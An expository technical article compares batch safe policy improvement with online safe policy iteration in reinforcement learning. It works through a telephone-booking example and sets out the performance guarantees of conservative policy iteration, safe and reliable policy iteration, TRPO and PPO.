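# Safe policy improvement from a fixed batch of data, and how it differs from online safe policy iteration

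## Two meanings of improving a policy safely

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Often a decision rule, called a policy, is already in use before learning starts, and the people who run it want a better one without risking a worse one. Researchers have worked on this problem in two settings. In batch safe policy improvement (SPI), an algorithm computes a new policy from a fixed set of records, and the policy then goes into use. In online safe policy iteration, an algorithm changes the policy a little at a time and collects new records after every change. Both offer a guarantee against getting worse, but the guarantees compare different things and rest on different evidence.

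### States, policies and returns

At each turn of a call, a telephone system that books medical appointments is in some *state*, which consists of what the caller wants, which details the system already has, and how often it has misheard. It then takes an *action*, such as asking for a date or passing the caller to a human. Its *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Each action is followed by a *reward*, for example 1 when a booking goes through and 0 otherwise. The *return* of a call is the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward t turns into the call is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a booking twenty turns away is worth about 0.36 of an immediate one, and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 20 turns. A policy's *performance* J(π) is its expected return from the start of a call. This setup is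 called a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The theory also uses two further quantities. The *advantage* A^π(s,a) is the change in expected return from state s if the system takes action a once and then follows π, instead of following π throughout. The *state distribution* d^π gives how often π visits each state, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. It depends on the policy. For example, a system that reads every date back to the caller will be near the end of a call with the wrong date much less often than one that never does.

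The log of past calls is the *batch*, a fixed set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state). The policy that produced it is usually also the *baseline*, whose performance the new policy must not fall below. An algorithm can use the batch to build an *estimated model*, an MDP whose probabilities are the observed frequencies and whose rewards are the observed means. If the system asked again after a mishearing four times and got a clear answer three times, the estimated probability of a clear answer is 3/4. If it asked again only once, the estimate is 1 or 0, and nothing in the model shows that this estimate is less reliable than the 3/4.

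### The two guarantees

Write π_b for the baseline and π′ for the new policy. The batch guarantee is

$$P\big(J(\pi') \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where J is performance in the real environment, the margin ζ is the loss that the guarantee tolerates and δ is the chance that it fails. (The probability can refer to the luck of the draw in collecting the batch. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start instead from a Bayesian version, with a probability over the environments that could have produced the batch.) Despite the name, nothing here requires an improvement. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ζ is slack, and an algorithm that always hands back the baseline satisfies the inequality perfectly. *Policy Learning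 with Abstention* (2025) has a stricter version with no slack: adopt a new policy only with a certificate, at high probability, that it beats the baseline.

The guarantee covers one *deployment*, the moment when the new policy starts running in the real environment. This suits the cases batch researchers have in mind, where a bad update can stay in effect for a long time. Laroche and colleagues mention software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, and crop management or clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to show. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise ties the batch criterion to situations where updates are rare and any change is a firm commitment.

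The online guarantee concerns a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k) \quad \text{for every } k .$$

In online safe policy iteration, each policy has to be no worse than its predecessor, so the reference point rises as learning goes on, whereas in the batch guarantee it stays fixed. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a result for their conservative policy iteration algorithm: with probability at least 1−δ, every update raises performance. They measure performance from a "restart distribution" of starting states that the experimenter chooses, which for the telephone system might include calls that begin in the middle of a misunderstanding. They note that an update cannot in general improve performance from those states and from the ordinary starting states at once.

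Papers in this area use terms inconsistently. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses "safe policy improvement" for the online setting, where each policy is compared with its predecessor. One of its theorems, for finite states and actions, restricts each update to a neighbourhood in which the *importance ratio*, an action's new probability divided by its old one, stays between 2−C and C for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action taken 2% of the time can rise to at most 3% in one update. If every update picks the policy in that neighbourhood with the largest expected advantage, performance never falls and converges to the optimum. The theorem has no δ because it assumes the true advantages are known.

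Both guarantees concern only expected return. A booking system could complete more bookings on average and still occasionally keep an emergency caller waiting in a menu, and neither inequality would reflect this unless the reward accounted for it. Simão notes that maximizing expected return gives no assurance about the worst trajectories, and Galesloot and colleagues make the same point about SPI in particular. They add a separate "shield" that removes actions with too high a worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state. Unlike SPI, the shield requires someone to list the unsafe states beforehand.

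### The performance difference lemma

How can anyone promise something about J(π′) before running π′? Most of the online theory goes through one identity, the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in their 2002 paper:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\; a\sim \pi'(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

In words, the gain from switching to π′ is 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of π′'s actions over π, where the average runs over the states that π′ visits. (Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ, which leaves the form of the identity unchanged.)

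To derive this, let π′ choose only the first action of a call and π all the rest. By the definition of advantage, the expected return changes by the average of A^π in the first state, over the actions that π′ takes there. If π′ also chooses the second action, this adds another average advantage, discounted by γ, in the state that π′'s first action led to. Continuing until π′ chooses every action gives a sum of average advantages in the states that π′ visits, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and factoring that out leaves an average over d^{π′}. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the same recursion line by line. With γ = 0.95, an average advantage of 0.01 per turn adds up to a gain of 0.2.

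The identity is exact, but two quantities on its right-hand side are unknown. One is d^{π′}, since nobody has yet run π′. The other is the true advantage A^π, which an algorithm has to estimate from trials, and trials are scarcest for the actions that π seldom takes. A new policy takes some of those actions more often, so the algorithm relies most on the estimates that are least accurate.

*Deep SPI* gives an example in which both unknowns go wrong together. In one region of the environment, there is an action that leads to a second region where every reward is negative, and the current policy almost never takes it. The data contain almost nothing from the second region, so a learned model can be badly wrong there while its average error on the data stays small. In the example, the model assigns a reward of 20 to part of that region. The best policy in the model therefore takes the rare action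 every time, and in the real environment it receives the negative rewards. The advantage estimate has the wrong sign, and the new policy ends up in states that the old one hardly visited.

A partial solution is to replace d^{π′} with d^π, which can be measured because π is already running. The result is the *policy advantage*, the advantage of π′'s actions averaged over the states that π visits. It approximates the real gain well only while π′ stays close to π, which is why conservative policy iteration mixes only a little of the new policy into the old. Keeping the policies close does not reduce errors in the estimated advantages, which shrink only with more trials.

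### A worked example with two actions

The simplest case that shows the problem has one decision per call. The telephone system opens with either an open-ended question (action A) or a menu (action B), and the reward is 1 if the caller gets an appointment. Every call starts in the same state and ends after one action, so the state distribution is the same for every policy and only the advantages are unknown.

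The baseline takes A 98% of the time and B 2%. The true success rates are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the baseline's performance is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.496. The true advantage of B is 0.3 − 0.496 = −0.196.

Now suppose the batch contains 100 calls, B comes up twice, as expected, and both of those calls succeed. The chance of two successes in two tries of B is 0.3², or 9%. The estimated model then gives B a success rate of 1.0 and A about 0.5, so the best policy in the model always takes B. Its predicted performance is 1.0, but its true performance is 0.3, about two fifths less than the baseline earned.

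The 9% covers only one way this goes wrong, which is two lucky tries. Over all the batches that 100 calls can produce, B comes out ahead of A in roughly 22%, and more than a third of those contain a single trial of B that happened to succeed. A procedure that always adopts the best policy in the estimated model therefore fails the batch guarantee at δ = 0.05 for any margin smaller than 0.196.

An online learner with the same two lucky calls would also be wrong about B, but suppose it raises B's probability only from 2% to 7%. True performance falls from 0.496 to 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.486, a drop of 0.01, so the clinic loses about ten appointments over the next 1,000 calls. The learner also tries B in about 70 of those calls, and about 21 succeed. Its estimate for B drops to around 0.3, with a standard error of 0.055. An action with a true success rate of 0.3 has a chance below one in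 a thousand of succeeding in at least half of 70 trials, so the learner can detect its mistake and reverse the increase.

Strictly speaking, this learner has broken the online guarantee, because 0.486 is less than 0.496. The small step kept the loss small until the learner could detect it from the new data. To avoid even a small loss, an algorithm must collect extra trials before it changes the policy, as conservative policy iteration does.

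Without the new calls, but with everything else unchanged, the learner raises B to 7%, finds the same two successes in the same 100 records, and raises B to 12%. Each full step gains about 0.025 in the estimated model but actually loses 0.01. After 19 steps B is at 97%, and the twentieth takes it to 100%. The total loss is 0.196, the same as if the learner had moved to 100% in a single step.

A batch method can also treat two observations as too few to act on and leave B at 2%. Performance then stays at 0.496.

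### How different are the two lines of research?

Work on the batch setting has mostly mentioned the online work in passing. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) gives it one sentence, calling its own line of research "very distinct" from online safe policy iteration because the online setting permits very conservative updates. As examples of the online work, it cites conservative policy iteration, a 2013 paper titled *Safe Policy Iteration*, a 2017 method that adapts the batch size in policy-gradient learning, and two widely used algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Simão repeated the remark in his thesis three years later, but softened "very distinct" to "distinct" and "very conservative" to "more conservative".

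Other researchers also separate the batch and online settings, but for different reasons. Laroche and colleagues argue that conservative policy iteration is hard to apply to a batch because the algorithm relies on sampling from the environment more or less at will until its advantage estimates are good enough, while a batch learner has only the samples it was given. Delgrange and colleagues, who work on the online setting, call it "fundamentally different" because the batch guarantees need error bounds across all state-action pairs, which is infeasible when the inputs are high-dimensional.

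The size of the updates can't be the whole difference between the two settings, although that is the literal meaning of the 2020 remark. An algorithm can also make tiny updates on a fixed batch, and in the telephone example the same five-point step was recoverable with 1,000 new calls and ruinous without them. A more charitable reading is that an online learner can be very cautious and still make progress, because each cautious step brings in data for the next one. A two-action example with convenient numbers can't show how far that reading holds for real algorithms, so it needs to be tested against them one at a time, starting with conservative policy iteration, the oldest on Simão and colleagues' list.

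## Conservative policy iteration: small steps with new samples each time

Conservative policy iteration began as a repair of an older method. Ordinary policy iteration estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the best-looking action in every state at once. The result is the *greedy* policy. With exact values, it is at least as good as the current policy everywhere. With estimated values it can be much worse, and Kakade and Langford start from the standard bound on the damage. If no state's estimated value is off by more than ε, switching to the greedy policy can lower performance by up to

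$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This follows from the performance difference lemma. An error of ε in the next state's value is discounted once, so it changes an action's estimated value by γε. One action can be overestimated by that much and another underestimated, so the greedy choice can be up to 2γε worse than the action it replaces. If that loss is repeated at every step, the lemma multiplies it by 1/(1−γ). Kakade and Langford scale values so that performance runs from 0 to R, the largest possible reward. On that scale, with R = 1 and γ = 0.95, an error of only 0.01 in the values allows a loss of up to 0.38.

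Policy iteration with an approximate value function can fail even on very small problems. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-state chain from Koller and Parr (2000). The learner moves left or right, and the two middle states give a reward of 1, so the best policy moves toward the middle. When started from the policy that always moves right, the algorithm ends up alternating between two suboptimal policies.

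### A gain in α and a penalty in α²

The remedy is to move only part of the way. Let π⁺ be the greedy policy, or any other target. The conservative update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi^{+}(a|s),$$

with α between 0 and 1. In effect, the new policy tosses a coin on every turn. With probability α the coin lands heads and the target picks the action; otherwise the current policy does.

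Write 𝔸 for the policy advantage of π⁺, and m for the size of its largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term, α𝔸/(1−γ), is the gain if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The second is a penalty for visiting different states. Until the coin first lands heads, the new policy acts just like the old one, so its states follow the old distribution and a heads gains 𝔸 on average. After an earlier heads, the system may be in states where π⁺ chooses badly, and the average advantage there can be lower by as much as 2m. By turn t, the chance of an earlier heads is 1−(1−α)^t, or about αt when α is small. A loss therefore takes two heads, one to leave the familiar states and another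 to act badly in the new ones, so the penalty grows with α² while the gain grows with α. As a result, any positive 𝔸 guarantees an improvement if α is small enough.

To get a usable rule, Kakade and Langford replace m by its largest possible value, R, and simplify the denominator in the pessimistic direction:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2R\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

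The right-hand side is largest at α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R), where its derivative is zero. At that step size, the first term is 𝔸²/(4R) and the penalty is half of that, so the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/(8R).

With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α and the guaranteed gain are both 0.00125. They are equal only because 𝔸/2 equals 1−γ here. A rise of 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale, takes 160 such steps if 𝔸 stays at 0.1, but 𝔸 normally shrinks as the policy improves. Over twenty turns, the new policy has about a 2.5% chance of taking at least one action from the target.

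The same argument run in the other direction caps the gain at the first term plus the penalty, which is 0.00375 here, so pessimism in the bound is not the main reason for the small number. Someone who could deploy only one new policy from a batch would see performance rise from, say, 0.5 to between 0.501 and 0.504. That is hardly worth the trouble of a deployment, so the step makes sense only as one of many.

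### What each step costs in data

The formula for α contains 𝔸, which is unknown in advance, so the full algorithm measures it before every update. A separate routine, the *greedy policy chooser*, first proposes the target. It can use any learning method, provided that the policy advantage of its proposal is within some tolerance τ of the best possible. A regression that predicts advantages is good enough if its error, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, stays below τ/2. This condition is much weaker than the one in the greedy bound, where the error has to be small in every state.

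The loop then runs as follows:

1. Get a target π⁺ from the policy chooser.
2. Estimate 𝔸 to within τ/3, using new trajectories.
3. If the estimate is below 2τ/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise subtract τ/3 from the estimate, put the result into the formula for α, update the policy and go back to step 1.

If the estimate passes the test in step 3, the true 𝔸 is at least τ/3, so every update gains at least τ²/(72R). Performance can't exceed R, so there are at most 72R²/τ² updates. When the algorithm stops, no policy has a policy advantage of 2τ or more over the current one. These guarantees hold with probability at least 1−δ, and none of the bounds involves the number of states.

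Each trajectory in step 2 starts from the restart distribution. The current policy runs for a random number of turns, stopping on each with probability 1−γ, so the state where it stops is a sample from the policy's state distribution. The algorithm then takes one action uniformly at random, lets the current policy resume, and adds up the discounted rewards. It multiplies the total by n(π⁺(a|s) − π(a|s)), where n is the number of actions, and averages over trajectories.

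Kakade and Langford give the number of trajectories only up to a constant, but the constant follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. For two actions, R = 1, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each update needs about 362,000 trajectories, and there can be up to 7,200 updates. (The proof in their appendix has a 36 where the inequality gives 72, which would halve the number of trajectories per update.) The worst case is therefore about 2.6 billion trajectories, not counting whatever the policy chooser needs.

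The uniformly random action matters more than these totals. In the telephone example, the baseline opens with a menu in 2% of calls, but half of these trajectories would try it. A log of ordinary calls would need about nine million calls to contain as many trials of the menu. Picking openings at random also lowers the share of calls that end in a booking, from 49.6% under the baseline to 40%. The online guarantee does not cover the calls that gather evidence between updates. That hardly matters in a simulator, but with real callers the random openings could easily lose more bookings than the update gains.

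### Why the algorithm needs restarts

Being able to restart from chosen states is a strong assumption. It is slightly weaker than assuming a generative model, which lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state, but much stronger than assuming only "irreversible" experience, in which the learner follows a single trajectory and can never go back.

Kakade and Langford want restarts because the states a policy visits on its own can provide poor data. In one of their examples, a corridor, two of the three actions lead away from the goal. At length 50, a policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the direction of improvement is zero. In another example, with only two states, a gradient method learning in one state visits the other less and less, from 20% of the time down to about one step in ten million,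 and performance plateaus for a long time. An online learner can therefore keep collecting new data indefinitely and still get almost none from the states where it needs them. Spreading the starting states more evenly avoids this.

The restart distribution also affects how good the final policy is. When the algorithm stops, the policy's performance is within 2τ/(1−γ) times a mismatch factor of the best possible. This factor is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often the returned policy visits it from the restart states, and it is never below 1. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is at least 4 on a performance scale that ends at 1, so it rules out no policy, although the guarantee against getting worse is still usable at this tolerance. Reducing the bound to 0.2 requires τ = 0.005 even if the mismatch factor is 1, which raises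 the limit on updates to 2.88 million.

### Larger steps from a better bound

The step of 0.00125 is so small partly because the formula assumes the worst about the target: that it disagrees completely with the current policy, and that its advantages spread over the widest possible range. In 2013 Pirotta and colleagues put measured quantities in place of both assumptions, and Metelli and colleagues later tightened the result to

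$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\alpha^2\gamma\, D\, S}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

D is the total change in action probabilities between π and π⁺ in each state, averaged over the states that π visits. The change in each state lies between 0 and 2. (The 2013 version used the largest change in any state instead of the average.) S is the gap between the target's highest and lowest average advantage across states. The best step is α = (1−γ)𝔸/(γDS), with a guaranteed gain of 𝔸²/(2γDS). If this α is above 1, the algorithm moves all the way to the target.

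In the worst case, D = 2 and S = 2R, this is Kakade and Langford's rule apart from a factor of γ. If instead D = 0.5 and S = 0.4, with γ and 𝔸 unchanged, α and the guaranteed gain both rise to 0.026, and eight steps are enough where 160 were needed before. D and S also shrink as the policy nears its target, so α can grow towards the end. In conservative policy iteration, α can only fall, along with the advantage, and the algorithm approaches the best policy without ever reaching it.

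Metelli and colleagues study three versions of safe policy iteration. The first uses a single α for all states. The second uses a separate α for each state and doesn't change the policy in states where the target has no positive advantage. The third, new in the 2021 paper, uses a separate α for each state-action pair, which makes a difference only when there are more than two actions.

They compared the methods using exact advantages on a chain of 50 states with γ = 0.9, where entering either of two particular states earns a reward. The single-α version reached the optimal policy in 44 iterations. The other two took more than 100 because their step sizes come from a looser bound, and the single-α version took almost 300 when it used that bound too. Ordinary greedy policy iteration needed only one iteration. When the advantages are exact, cautious steps only slow convergence, and Metelli and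 colleagues say these methods are for cases where the greedy policy is only an estimate.

### From exact advantages to sampled ones

The sampled versions lose part of the improvement. S depends on the most extreme states, which take many samples to estimate accurately, so these versions go back to using a worst-case value for S and the largest policy change in any state. If the target completely reverses the current policy in even one state, the first step is about as small as Kakade and Langford's. The algorithm also subtracts the largest possible estimation error from the measured advantage before it computes α, much as theirs does.

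Metelli and colleagues tested the sampled versions on the four-state chain with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, starting from the policy that always heads away from the middle. The order changed, with the per-state version now improving fastest, followed by the single-α version and then, well behind, conservative policy iteration. A tighter tolerance (0.05 instead of 0.1) allowed larger steps and produced better final policies, because less was subtracted from the measured advantage for safety.

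Both versions need many samples for each update. By the paper's formulas, at a tolerance of 0.05, the policy chooser needs about 33,000 trajectories of nine moves per update. The single-α version uses these same trajectories to estimate the advantage. In a problem with four states and two actions, the per-state version needs roughly 29,000 more trajectories from each of the eight state-action pairs, or about 1.86 million moves per update. It must also be able to start in any state and try any action there, which is more than a restart distribution provides.

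The guarantees are also weaker with sampled advantages. With exact advantages, the single-α version provably reaches the optimal policy in a finite number of updates, if that policy is unique and every policy visits every state. For sampled advantages, Metelli and colleagues prove that the same is true at some tolerance, but its size depends on facts about the environment that nobody knows beforehand, such as the performance gap between the best and second-best policies. A user can compute the guarantee for one update at a chosen δ. To cover a run of known length, the user divides δ by the number of updates; for a run with no fixed end, update i can use about 0.61δ/i². The required sample grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the four-state chain, dividing δ by a thousand a little more than doubles the policy chooser's sample.

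The 2021 paper also includes experiments in a prison environment and a simplified version of Blackjack. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the 2021 paper's experiments as showing that ordinary policy iteration often learns quickly but can stall or oscillate, while the cautious methods learn more slowly but reach better policies in some domains.

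### How many samples an update deserves

A fixed number of samples per update is wasteful early on and too small later. By the formulas above, if the estimate of 𝔸 can be off by Δ, the guaranteed gain is (𝔸−Δ)²/(8R), where 𝔸 now stands for the estimate, and the number of trajectories needed grows as 1/Δ². The guaranteed gain per trajectory is largest at Δ = 𝔸/2. For an estimated advantage of 0.1, this gives a gain of 0.0003, a quarter of the gain with an exact advantage, so a rise of 0.2 takes 640 updates instead of 160. If those updates share a total failure probability of 5%, each needs about 32,500 trajectories (for two actions, ignoring the small bias from cutting trajectories short), or 21 million in total.

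When the advantage halves to 0.05, an update at the same failure probability needs four times as many trajectories and guarantees a quarter of the gain, so each unit of guaranteed improvement takes sixteen times as many. It therefore makes sense to collect small samples while large advantages remain and larger samples later. In 2017, Papini and colleagues brought this kind of adaptation to policy-gradient learning with a method that adjusts the batch size as learning proceeds. Metelli and colleagues count it among several works based on the idea that a learner can move further from its current policy when its estimates are more certain. With a fixed batch, the existing data determine Δ. If Δ exceeds the estimated advantage, this reasoning doesn't justify any change to the policy.

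### When a fitted function replaces the table

Large problems have too many states to store a value for each one. Learners then use *function approximation*, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, produces all the values. Correcting one value changes others. Eshwar and colleagues argue that the step-by-step guarantees of conservative and safe policy iteration no longer hold in this setting, because the theory relies on accurate values for essentially every state-action pair. A limited class of functions may be unable to represent those values even with unlimited data.

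They give a small example with γ = 0.9. In each of two starting states, the learner can stay, for a reward of −1, or jump, for a reward of −2, to a third state that gives a reward of −10 on every turn forever. Always staying has value −10, and jumping has value −92. The function class requires that if staying has value p, jumping has value 2p + 15. A policy that always stays produces data only about staying. A standard fit to those data correctly gives p = −10, but it therefore estimates the value of jumping as −5. The greedy policy then jumps, and performance falls from −10 to −92. Even a small step does harm, since mixing in a 1% chance of jumping lowers performance to −17.5.

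The argument applies to versions of the algorithm that compute advantages from the fitted values. It applies less to Kakade and Langford's original, which uses the fitted function only to propose the target and measures the target's advantage on new trajectories with random actions. Half of those trajectories would jump and yield −92, so the algorithm would stop. A batch learner couldn't run this check on records from the policy that always stays, because they contain no jumps.

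Eshwar and colleagues' own solution changes how the learner fits values. Their reliable policy iteration accepts an estimate only if, for every state-action pair, it is no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows under the current policy. Any estimate that meets this condition is at or below the true values. The new estimate must also be at least as high as the previous one for every pair, and the algorithm picks the qualifying estimate farthest from the previous one. A conservative variant adds a mixture update whose α accounts for the approximation error.

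This restores only a weaker form of the original guarantee, in which the estimates never fall and the true value of each policy never drops below its estimate. Actual performance can still go down between updates, because the bound for a conservative update compares the new policy's true performance with the old policy's estimated performance rather than its true performance. In the three-state example, the algorithm starts with an estimate of −57.5 for staying. No other function in the class meets the conditions, so the algorithm keeps that estimate and goes on staying. It avoids the disaster but can't learn anything more, and its certified lower bound remains 47.5 below the policy's true value. The paper presents such stagnation as an acceptable tradeoff for reliability. None of these guarantees involves a δ, because they assume that the learner can evaluate the condition exactly, which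 requires a known model of the environment.

In the experiments with known models, reliable policy iteration had the best average final performance on both an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and a 50-state chain. Conservative and safe policy iteration produced estimates very close to the true returns, but this did not lead to better policies. The chain result deserves some caution because each method's score there comes from the best of ten random feature sets.

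For neural networks, Eshwar and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty during training, tuned so that about 75% of the checks succeed. The estimates then tend to satisfy the lower bound, but this is no longer guaranteed. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, this version averaged a final return of about 320 over five runs, compared with 200 for DDPG, the standard algorithm they modified. Its estimates mostly stayed below the returns it achieved.

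## Trust-region updates: TRPO, PPO and what remains of the guarantee

A mixture update is awkward when the policy is a neural network, because every update adds another network. After 160 updates, the program has to store 161 networks and draw one at random on each turn. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) avoided the mixture by proving a similar bound for any new policy that stays close to the current one. Its algorithm, TRPO, and a simpler successor, PPO, became two of the most popular ways to train neural-network policies. Both often work, even though they take far larger steps than the theorem can justify.

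### A distance between policies

The theorem measures closeness by *total variation*. For two sets of action probabilities p and q, this is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)| ,$$

the amount of probability that has to move to turn p into q. Raising the telephone system's menu from 2% of calls to 7% gives a total variation of 0.05.

Let α now be the largest total variation between π and π′ in any state. (A mixture with weight α never moves more than α, so the symbol keeps its role.) Let 𝔸 be the policy advantage of π′, and A_max the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Then

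$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; J(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2 .$$

The first two terms on the right form the *surrogate objective*, which estimates the performance of π′ as if it visited the same states as π. The proof pairs the two policies so that they share their random draws and choose the same action with probability at least 1−α on every turn. A disagreement corresponds to heads in conservative policy iteration's coin toss. An error requires two disagreements, which again gives the factor α².

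TRPO works with a second measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is 0 when p and q agree, and it grows without limit as q gives up an action that p takes. For the change from 2% to 7% it is about 0.026. The square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence keeps the total variation small as well. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker inequality without the half and get

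$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; J(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where the divergence is the largest in any state.

Let M(π′) be the right-hand side. When π′ = π, the policy advantage and the divergence are both zero, so M(π) = J(π). If an algorithm picks the π′ that maximizes M, then M(π′) is at least J(π). True performance J(π′) is at least M(π′), so it can't fall below J(π). At worst, the maximum is at π itself and the policy doesn't change.

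The problem is that C is large, at 39,600 times A_max when γ = 0.99. Moving a share α of the probability from the worst action to the best raises the average advantage by at most 2αA_max, so the surrogate can gain at most 200αA_max. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000013, whatever the size of the advantages. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) restates the bound with the factor of one half kept in, which halves C and raises this limit to about 0.00005.

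### What TRPO changes

Schulman and colleagues found the steps allowed by the theory prohibitively small, so TRPO drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate under a fixed limit κ on the KL divergence. The policies within that limit form the *trust region*. In the locomotion experiments κ was 0.01, nearly 800 times the largest divergence at which their penalized bound can guarantee improvement. Whereas a penalty stops an update where the possible damage outweighs the gain, a fixed limit can let it go to the edge of the trust region even when the gain is tiny.

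The limit also applies to the average divergence over the states that the current policy visits, because limiting every state separately would mean too many constraints. A state that takes up one turn in a thousand can then have a divergence of 10 while the average stays at 0.01. A divergence of 10 is enough to reduce an action's probability from 1 to about 1 in 22,000. Schulman and colleagues compared limiting the average with limiting the maximum on cart-pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, because it was the only task where the maximum was practical to compute. Learning was somewhat slower with the maximum, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. But the cart-pole policy had only six parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about large networks.

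The theorem assumes exact advantages, but TRPO estimates them from samples and, unlike conservative policy iteration, subtracts no allowance for estimation error. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) notes that Kakade and Langford's treatment of this error would carry over, but omits it for simplicity. TRPO also solves the constrained problem only approximately. It uses a linear approximation to the surrogate and a quadratic approximation to the divergence to choose a direction, then searches along that direction for an acceptable step.

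One variant, *vine*, gets better advantage estimates by resetting a simulator to states the policy has visited and trying several actions from each. This requires the same ability to restart that Kakade and Langford wanted. Vine scored higher than ordinary sampling on two of seven Atari games, lower on four and the same on one, with a single run per game.

TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient never got the hopping or walking robot to move forward, so replacing the penalty with a limit seems to have helped in practice. The paper's abstract claims only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". The evidence is learning curves averaged over five runs, and an average can rise steadily even when individual runs dip.

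### A permitted loss larger than the whole scale

Two years later, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that fits TRPO as people run it, with a limit on the average divergence:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; -\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2} ,$$

where m is the size of the largest average advantage of π′ in any single state. The current policy is itself in the trust region and has a policy advantage of zero, so the best policy in the region has a surrogate gain of at least zero. That leaves only the penalty for visiting different states, which in their version is 2γm/(1−γ)² times the average total variation. The average total variation is at most √(κ/2), and multiplying out gives the formula.

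For κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 1, the square root is 0.141 and γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900, so the permitted loss is about 1,400. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy's performance lies between 0 and 100. Even an update that took performance from 100 to 0 would satisfy the bound, so at these settings the theorem gives no information about a single update.

Setting m = 1 may not be too pessimistic, because 1 is only the largest reward for a single turn, and advantages on this scale can in principle approach 100. But m shrinks when the policy barely changes. If the divergence were at most 0.01 in every state and no single action had an advantage above 1, m would be at most 0.14 and the permitted loss at most 198, about twice the scale. The loss drops below 100 only when m is below 0.07, and TRPO doesn't check m. With m = 1, κ would have to be about 0.000000005 to bring the permitted loss down to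 1.

Achiam and colleagues say their result tightens the link between theory and practice. That is fair for the form of the constraint, since using the average divergence was previously only a heuristic. But they too rely on experiments as evidence of steady improvement at practical step sizes. Their algorithm adds limits on separate costs, such as damage to equipment, and the bound on how far an update can overshoot a cost limit has the same factor of √(2κ)γ/(1−γ)².

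### What clipping limits in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted something easier to program than a constrained optimization. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of turns, estimates an advantage A for each action taken, and then makes several passes over these records to maximize the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big).$$

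Here r is the importance ratio, clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint, and c is typically 0.2. After the last pass, PPO discards the records and collects new ones.

Suppose a call that opened with the menu went better than expected. Raising the menu's probability from 2% increases the objective until the probability reaches 2.4% (r = 1.2), after which the objective is flat. If the call went worse than expected, lowering the probability increases the objective until r falls to 0.8. If r has moved in the wrong direction, the clipping doesn't apply, and the full slope remains to correct it. For comparison, a KL limit of 0.01 would let the menu's probability rise to about 4.6%.

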